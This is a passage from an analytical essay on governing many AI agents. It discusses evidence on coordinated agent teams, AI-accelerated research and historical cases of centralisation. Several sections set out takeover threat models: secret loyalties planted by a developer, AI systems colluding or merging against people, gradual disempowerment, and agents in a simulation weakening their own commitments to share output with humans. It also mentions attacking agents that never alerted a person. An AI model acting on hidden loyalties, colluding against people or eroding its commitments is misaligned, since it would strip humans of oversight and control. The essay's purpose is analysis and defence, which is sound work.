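Coordinators caught more of some kinds of error. Agents overlooked information from earlier in the task in 8.3% of cases under a coordinator, 11.2% among peers and 24.1% when they worked separately. Kim and colleagues also report "error amplification", an estimate of how much extra work errors cause, of 4.4 under a coordinator, 7.8 among peers and 17.2 for separate agents. Separate agents failed at 63.0% of tasks, compared with 53.4% for one agent, so the 17.2 does not mean that they failed 17 times as often. The amplification figures did not reliably predict success once the researchers had accounted for other features of the teams.

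A model in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) shows why a central coordinator can help. If five agents each handle part of a job and each has a 2% chance of making an error that ruins the whole job, the job fails 9.6% of the time. A coordinator that catches 80% of the errors reduces this to about 2%. The model assumes that the agents' errors are independent, and this example leaves out the coordinator's own errors. If the coordinator itself ruins 3% of jobs, the failure rate rises to about 5%.

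### Later tests of coordinated teams

Kim and colleagues found that teams of agents tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones pass that mark on many more tasks, so if the threshold holds, teams should offer fewer gains today. But the statistical support for the threshold is weaker when the analysis accounts for correlation between results from the same set of tasks.

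In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested the 45% rule in about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations for airlines, shops and telecom companies. The multi-agent team had a coordinator that spoke to the customer, an agent that used the database and an adviser on company policy. On average, the team scored 28 points lower than a single agent. It scored 13 and 22 points lower in the two settings where the rule predicted that a team would do better. When there was no limit on how much the agents could write, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as much text.

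A design flaw caused part of this failure. The coordinator had never seen descriptions of the tools it was ordering the database agent to use, and about three quarters of its orders to change the database were not carried out exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a corrected version but did not run the full test on it. The problem resembles the one Hayek described, because the planner lacked knowledge that only the worker had. The study did not test a team of peers, so it shows only that this coordinator did worse than a single agent.

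A smaller pilot, *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), had agents work out value-added tax. With equal amounts of text, the researchers could not distinguish the coordinated team's results from a single agent's.

Researchers also disagree about which part of a coordinated team matters most. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), a coordinator that reasoned at length scored between 23.0 and 23.6 whether its workers were small or almost twenty times larger. But Kim and colleagues found that on web research, strong workers under a weak coordinator did better than weak workers under a strong one. The two studies used different models and tasks, so neither result is a safe general rule.

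Large groups of agents may not need a coordinator. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), up to 128 agents post findings to a shared message store, and nobody assigns the work. Performance kept improving up to that size. When an added agent failed at every step, the group lost only that agent's contribution because no other agent was waiting for it, whereas a faulty coordinator would have held up everyone. However, the faulty agent only returned error messages, and one that posted convincing lies could do more damage.

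### Performance, safety and legitimacy

Most of these experiments measure whether a team finishes its task, not whether it works safely, and a team can finish more tasks while also doing more harm. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026), a survey of medical agents, says that a coordinator gives people clear points at which to intervene but can also become a single point of failure. Yang and Shi tested one kind of harm, database changes that company policy forbids, such as cancelling a ticket that the airline's rules protect. Their policy adviser did not measurably reduce these changes. The team more often ran out of its budget or did nothing, which is safer for the database but doesn't help the customer.

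Debate among agents does not guarantee safety. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that groups of larger models agreed almost completely and corrected very few errors, while smaller models stayed more independent. In a group that agrees so readily, a persuasive mistake by the first agent to speak could spread to the rest.

None of the team experiments tests legitimacy, meaning whether the people affected have good reason to accept the coordinator's authority. All the agents on a team worked on the same assignment, so nobody had to decide whose interests came first. A coordinator serving rival firms would have to decide that whenever two urgent jobs arrived together, and a high score on financial analysis would not give it the right to do so.

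The river cases show that good performance and legitimacy do not always go together. Residents of both halves of a Brazilian county voted on whether to split it, but the people downstream, who would get the extra sewage, had no vote. Chinese provinces cut their border pollution without asking voters on either side. A new authority should therefore have to show both that it reduces harm and that the people who bear the harm can hold it to account.

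### Forests taken from villages and given back

Nepal is a well-known case of centralisation that went wrong. The government nationalised the country's forests in 1957, partly to protect them, but had too few foresters to guard them. Villagers who had looked after nearby woods lost much of their reason to continue, and on the usual account, people cut wood while they still could. No controlled study of the takeover exists, and some of the damage may have begun earlier.

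There is better evidence on Nepal's return of forests to villages, which began in the late 1970s. Community groups received the right to use and manage a forest, while the state kept ownership of the land. Oldekop and colleagues (2019) compared subdistricts that had been similar at the start but differed in how far community forestry had spread. *Community-managed forests reduce deforestation and poverty* (Mandal, 2019) reports that they found a 37% relative reduction in deforestation and a 4.3% reduction in poverty over the decade or so after 2001. An area that would otherwise have lost 100 hectares of forest would have lost 63. The University of Michigan's *Community forest management reduces both deforestation and poverty in Nepal* reports that areas with community forestry were 51% more likely to see both fall.

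Villages chose whether to form these groups, and matching similar places can't rule out differences that nobody recorded, such as a capable local leader. Economic Development & Institutions' *Community Forestry Management Mechanisms behind a success story in Nepal* (2021) also cites a study by Bluffstone and colleagues in which formal community forests stored no more carbon than forests that villagers managed informally. Both findings can be true. Official recognition may have changed little where villagers were already managing a forest well, and most of the gain may have come where nobody had been in charge.

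Nepal's forests and Brazil's rivers differ in who is harmed by neglect. Villagers who strip their forest have to walk further for firewood, while a county that pollutes its river sends most of the harm downstream. Nepal's villagers also knew who was cutting what, which a ministry in Kathmandu did not.

### When a centre is worth having

Large spillovers are the strongest reason for a central authority, but its scope needs to extend only as far as the harm does. A river needs an authority for its whole basin, while a marketplace whose agents harm only each other can govern itself. If agents break into other companies' systems, the authority has to cover all the platforms involved. A single rule works less well where conditions differ, so a central authority that also regulated local matters would lose some of its benefit.

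A central authority also has an advantage when a single failure could do irreversible harm to everyone, because nobody could learn from the mistake and try again. The fishers at Alanya could spend a decade on trial and error because a bad season ruined nobody else and the fish came back. If one agent could release a deadly virus, as in Bostrom's vulnerable-world argument, one careless owner could cause a disaster however careful the others were. The centre's task would then resemble the WHO's, which was to find the weakest member and help it before it failed.

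For some problems, having everyone follow the same standard matters more than which standard they follow. Hammond and colleagues' two driving models blocked an ambulance because they followed different countries' rules. Either rule would have let it past if both models had followed it. Identity checks and emergency stop signals for agents also need a common standard. The standard should cover how systems connect, while leaving owners free to choose different models and monitors. If every platform had to use the same monitor, they would all miss the same violations.

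A central authority also needs goals it can measure, and agents would probably exploit gaps in the measurements even faster than Chinese officials did. The authority could count unauthorised data transfers quite easily, but it would struggle to count the customers whom agents had subtly misled. If it punished only the transfers, owners would have little reason to stop their agents misleading customers. Random inspections of things outside the published targets would help, provided the inspectors could penalise what they found.

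Speed in an emergency may be another reason, though Rehm's simulated dictators offer only weak evidence for it.

None of these cases is evidence for a sovereign that nobody can check. Brazil's government answers to voters, and WHO members could refuse to cooperate or withhold their money. No election can remove China's central government, but it relied on provincial officials to carry out its plan. Its next plan, in 2011, added targets for mercury and phenol. The AI coordinators ran inside experiments that their designers could stop at any time. Suharto came closest to unchecked power over a resource, and he used it to reward his allies for three decades, until an economic crisis helped bring him down.

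## Whether an order of many agents would stay plural and serve people

An order of many agents could start with power well divided and still end up with a sovereign that nobody chose. One owner might gain so much power that the others could no longer restrain it, or the agents might combine and act as one. Even an order that stayed plural could stop serving people once the agents and their owners no longer needed anything from them.

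### How a lead could grow

AI systems now help design, test and debug their successors. If better systems do more of this work, the developer with the best system may also improve its systems fastest, and a modest lead could grow into the decisive lead that defenders of a singleton expect.

Much depends on which developers get the speed-up. Suppose two developers each gain 1 unit of capability a month, and the leader is 6 units ahead. If only the leader's pace doubles, it will be 18 units ahead after a year. If both double their pace, the leader stays 6 units ahead, but the follower can cover that distance in three months instead of six.

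More likely, each developer's pace depends on how good its own systems are. The follower then goes through the same stages as the leader six months later, but each six months brings more progress than the last. A six-month lag equals 6 units of progress at the original pace and about 24 once the pace has quadrupled. A developer could therefore stop being a serious rival while remaining only six months behind.

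Published research, departing staff and training models on a rival's answers all help followers catch up. Secrecy makes this harder, since the leading developers have stronger, unreleased models.

### Evidence from Anthropic and Google

The most thorough measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power and headcount. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the staff estimate that scores on a combined index of benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

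Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. This may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not resemble messier real work. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

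By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models published a month earlier, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. AI was automating some parts of the work, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Then, in an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, as The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports. Both statements could be true if AI is only offsetting what would otherwise have been a slowdown, or if a lot changed in a few weeks.

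Neither company's evidence shows a runaway lead. METR compared Anthropic's pace with Anthropic's own past, and rivals may have sped up as well. Several developers still compete at the front. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only some months behind the strongest closed ones. That makes it hard for any one company to monopolise today's abilities, but if progress keeps accelerating, a gap of a few months will matter much more.

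### A coup with few accomplices

A developer with a large lead would still have to turn it into power over other people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could make this easier by removing the need for human accomplices. A general seizing a government needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the ministries running, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. With AI systems that could fight, plan and administer, the general would not need their cooperation.

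They describe three ways this could happen. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to that person. A developer could train systems with a secret loyalty, which would stay hidden while governments and companies adopted them. Or a small group could keep the most powerful systems to itself and use them to plan strategy, develop weapons or attack computer networks.

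Secret loyalties are the most troubling possibility for an order of many agents. A country might have a million agents with a hundred thousand owners, but if most of the agents came from one developer, those agents could all turn against their owners at once. Even an excellent register of owners would not reveal this risk. Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties, requiring them to refuse to help with a coup, and giving several independent bodies access to the strongest capabilities.

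The argument is about what is possible. No such coup is on record, so past cases can't show how likely one is. A developer would also have to hide the model's loyalty from its own staff and everyone who tested the model. Still, the mechanism fits Weingast's account, in which rulers keep constitutional limits when enough people can jointly refuse to cooperate, because a ruler with obedient machines has less reason to care who refuses.

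### Agents that merge

An order of many agents can become a single power without any one owner winning. Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that any group of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as one agent, and that superintelligent systems with different goals would cooperate with one another but not with humans.

The argument rests on the premise that conflict wastes resources. In a simple example, two AI systems compete for 100 units of resources. A fight would destroy 30 units and give system A a 60% chance of winning the remaining 70, so fighting is worth an average of 42 units to A and 28 to B. Both do better if they instead build a joint successor that spends 60 units on A's goal and 40 on B's. A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 implies that if the successor's choices are as consistent as a single rational agent's, and it favours whatever both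 original systems favour, it must act as though it maximised a weighted sum of their goals.

A merger between two AI systems, A and B, would be bad for people even if neither system disliked them. Say that A has 45% of all power, B has 35% and people have 20%. While A and B are rivals, each needs people's support to be sure of beating the other, so people can ask for something in return. After a merger, people face a single system with 80%. A could ally with people instead of B, but on Yudkowsky's account the machines can check one another's intentions by reasoning about code, and people can't take part in that.

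Drexler thinks designers can make collusion hard by giving AI systems different training, tasks and knowledge. A secret plan fails if any participant reports it. If 20 independent systems join a plan and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, the plan stays secret only about 12% of the time. If the 20 are copies that all make the same decision, it stays secret 90% of the time. Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, suggests making reports more likely by training agents to recognise bad behaviour in others, keep the evidence and describe it clearly to people.

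The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face supports Drexler's worry about copies, since nearly all the attacking agents ran on one model and none tried to alert a person. The attack doesn't show how agents running on a mix of models would behave. But models from different companies already make many of the same errors, so they may also share a reluctance to alert people.

Merging also has a technical obstacle. Before an AI system gives up its separate existence, it has to be sure that the successor will pursue the agreed mixture of goals. Nobody can yet prove that about a large neural network, and the AI systems would face the same alignment problem that people have not solved. Full mergers therefore look unlikely until someone has a good solution. Looser combinations, such as a cartel or a joint company, need only a way to punish whoever breaks the deal, and they could be enough to leave people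 out.

### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no agent seizes power or conspires. Economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. As AI takes over these roles, the institutions lose a practical reason to serve people.

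A government that raises 100 a year, 70 of it from taxes on wages, would lose most of its income in a general strike, so it has to take workers seriously. If AI later does most of the work and wage taxes bring in only 5, the same strike would hardly matter. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil revenue, which often depend less on their citizens' consent.

The changes could also reinforce one another. Companies that earn more by employing AI can spend more on lobbying for rules that suit AI-run companies, and media that AI produces might make those rules seem natural. This could happen without any single step looking alarming, and firms and governments that hold back risk falling behind those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become irreversible and might end in human extinction.

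Critics reasonably object that people would foresee this. If AI systems do what their owners want, owners can ask them for warnings and advice, and voters can tax the new wealth while they still have the vote. People may also keep their influence through property, as Hanson's retirees do. On this view, a serious loss of control would require misaligned AI or a deliberate power grab, both familiar problems.

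That answers only part of the argument. People who own shares in AI companies may well do fine, but most people live mainly on wages and would depend on others' willingness to share. Foresight also doesn't solve a collective-action problem, because a company that sees the trend can still lose by being the only one to resist it. The oil comparison supports both sides. Norway kept a strong democracy after it found oil, probably because its institutions were already accountable, which suggests that a country with good rules could handle a similar change. But Norway still relies on its citizens to staff its army, police and courts, which a country with an AI economy might not need to do.

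### A farm economy in which sharing is a handicap

Chassang built a small economy to test whether AI agents would keep providing for people who no longer produce anything. Half of its 100 farms grow barley and half grow hops, and a farm must trade with one of the other kind to make beer. Each agent then decides how much beer to send to humans and how much to invest in expansion. In every round, 40 farms die and the survivors win the vacant places in proportion to what they invested.

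Each agent follows a constitution, a short list of written principles. New farms inherit it from the farm that acquired them, and agents revise it after each round based on their results. A farm that sends away half its beer has half as much to invest, so it wins half as many new farms as an equally productive farm that keeps all of it. Selection therefore works against any principle that requires sharing. Defenders of a singleton describe the same pressure when they say that competition eliminates values that put their holders at a disadvantage.

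Farms can resist it by refusing to trade with selfish partners, because they can read a partner's constitution before they agree. The four constitutions that Chassang tested all asked farms to send humans a large share of their beer.

- Altruists shared half and traded with anyone.
- Enforcers also rejected partners who did not commit to sharing at least 40%.
- Norm enforcers also rejected partners who weren't selective about their own partners.
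- Pragmatic norm enforcers relaxed these rules when sharing had become rare. They sent humans 30% instead of half when a partner made no commitment to share, and they applied the full trading restrictions only if farms had sent humans more than 40% of their beer in the previous round.

Every farm in a run began with the same constitution. The agents used GPT-6 Luna, and the figures are averages over ten runs of 100 rounds.

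| Starting constitution | Beer sent to humans | Share of all beer | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 2,371 | 14% | 99% |
| Enforcer | 3,412 | 22% | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 3,472 | 27% | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 4,334 | 33% | 77% |

Norm enforcers sent humans a larger share of the beer than ordinary enforcers did, but hardly any more beer overall, because they turned down so many trades that total production fell. The pragmatic version did best, although its advantage over the other two kinds of enforcer was only borderline significant.

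A mathematical version of the economy explains both results. Under ordinary enforcement, if everyone shares, a farm loses nothing by dropping its rule against selfish partners, and once enough farms have dropped the rule, selfish ones can spread. A norm that also excludes farms that don't enforce it prevents this and can drive out a few deviants.

A norm-enforcing population can't survive a large group of selfish farms. If norm enforcers share half their beer and a third of the farms are selfish, a selfish farm finds a willing partner a third of the time and invests all its beer. A norm enforcer finds one two thirds of the time but invests only half, so the two types grow equally fast. If more than a third are selfish, the selfish farms grow faster and take over. Norm enforcers would then need to exceed two thirds of the population to take over again, so chance changes push the population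 towards selfishness far more easily than back. With ten farms and rare mutations that are equally likely in either direction, norm enforcers would dominate only about 0.2% of the time.

Pragmatic farms avoid this by behaving like selfish farms while they are in a minority and sharing only when they are numerous enough to exclude others. In the model, they then dominate at least half the time. People would receive nothing in bad periods so that the farms that would provide for them later survive.

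Sharing declined under all four constitutions in the simulation, and under the first three it had fallen to about 6% of output in the last 20 rounds. Agents usually weakened their promise to humans, made it conditional or replaced it with notes on which seeds grew best. They seldom deleted it outright. Even the pragmatic constitution did not stop the decline, probably because there are many more ways to weaken a principle than to restore it.

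We can infer little about real AI systems from the speed of the decline, since Chassang set high rates of death and rewriting to save time. He also made the setting deliberately bleak, with no human control after the start. Selfish farms would have no advantage if agents could not edit the principle about sharing, or if a tax took the same share of every farm's beer before the farm could expand. But a central backstop outside the competition would have to prevent the edits or collect the tax.

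Chassang acknowledges that this kind of enforcement needs constitutions that others can observe and cannot succeed if production becomes heavily concentrated. For example, a farm that could grow both crops and brew its own beer would lose nothing if its neighbours refused to trade.

### Bargains whose terms people cannot judge

People can end up worse off even if they keep control of the economy as a whole. In Project Deal, a week-long market for Anthropic staff in December 2025, Claude agents negotiated by Slack message without human intervention. In some runs, each person had an even chance of getting the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Baronchelli reports that people with the weaker agent earned less as sellers and paid more as buyers, and didn't notice.

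The participants saw only the deal they got, so they couldn't tell that a better agent would have got them a better one. They were colleagues trading small items, and the gap may be different for rents or wages. But people still wouldn't see the deal they had missed, which undermines the usual defence of markets, that customers leave a supplier who serves them badly.

This is easier to fix with software agents than with human brokers. A consumer association could replay a negotiation with several agents and publish how much each obtained. It would need records of real bargains and permission to run the competing agents.

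### Institutions between laboratories and users

An association of that kind fits the proposal in Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* to strengthen the bodies that already stand between laboratories and users. For example, a medical licensing body can refuse to certify practices that use unsafe tools, an insurer can charge more to doctors who ignore professional norms, and a hospital's procurement officer can decline to buy. The essay rejects replacing large AI companies with small, community-owned models. It asks who would count as the community, and who would pay for the computers, set the standards and settle disputes.

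One argument for having many bodies oversee AI is that cancer doctors learn what an AI tool does well and badly by using it with patients, knowledge a central regulator can't have in advance. Another is that a laboratory can capture one regulator more easily than it can satisfy or outmanoeuvre dozens of independent bodies. A reader of the essay objected that taxi drivers asked to judge self-driving cars might call them unsafe to protect their own jobs, whereas Ostrom's fishers wanted both to catch fish and to preserve the stock.

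Cosmos Institute concedes that these bodies cannot undo the concentration of frontier AI in a handful of laboratories, but expects them to provide a counterweight. Whether they can depends on how far ahead the leading laboratory is. If its diagnostic model misses 2% of cancers and the best alternative misses 2.1%, a licensing body that bans the leading model over its safety record causes 10 extra missed cases among 10,000 patients with cancer. If the alternative misses 4%, the ban causes 200, and doctors and patients will press the body to lift it. The check therefore weakens as the lead grows, which is when people would most need it.

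It also works only on what a laboratory sells. A laboratory that used its strongest model privately, to speed up its own research or to gain political power, would have no customers who could refuse it. Checking for such use requires access to the laboratory, and METR's work at Anthropic shows how much a private body can do with that access. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers go faster.

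METR was still free to disagree in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted the company's view that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. On 10 November, five days after the review appeared, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for such acceleration, citing what it expected of future models rather than what it had observed. An outside evaluator can thus put pressure on a laboratory that gives it access, but it could do little about one that refused unless a government gave it a legal right to that access.

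A government that wanted to check the strongest laboratory would also need capable AI of its own. Chassang suggests reserving some models, stronger than those in wide use, for monitoring and intervention, much as doctors save certain antibiotics for infections that resist the rest. Whoever controlled these models would have the kind of lead that an order of many agents is supposed to prevent. Dividing access among a court, a legislature's auditors and an independent safety agency would reduce that danger, but only if each could run the models without the laboratory's permission.
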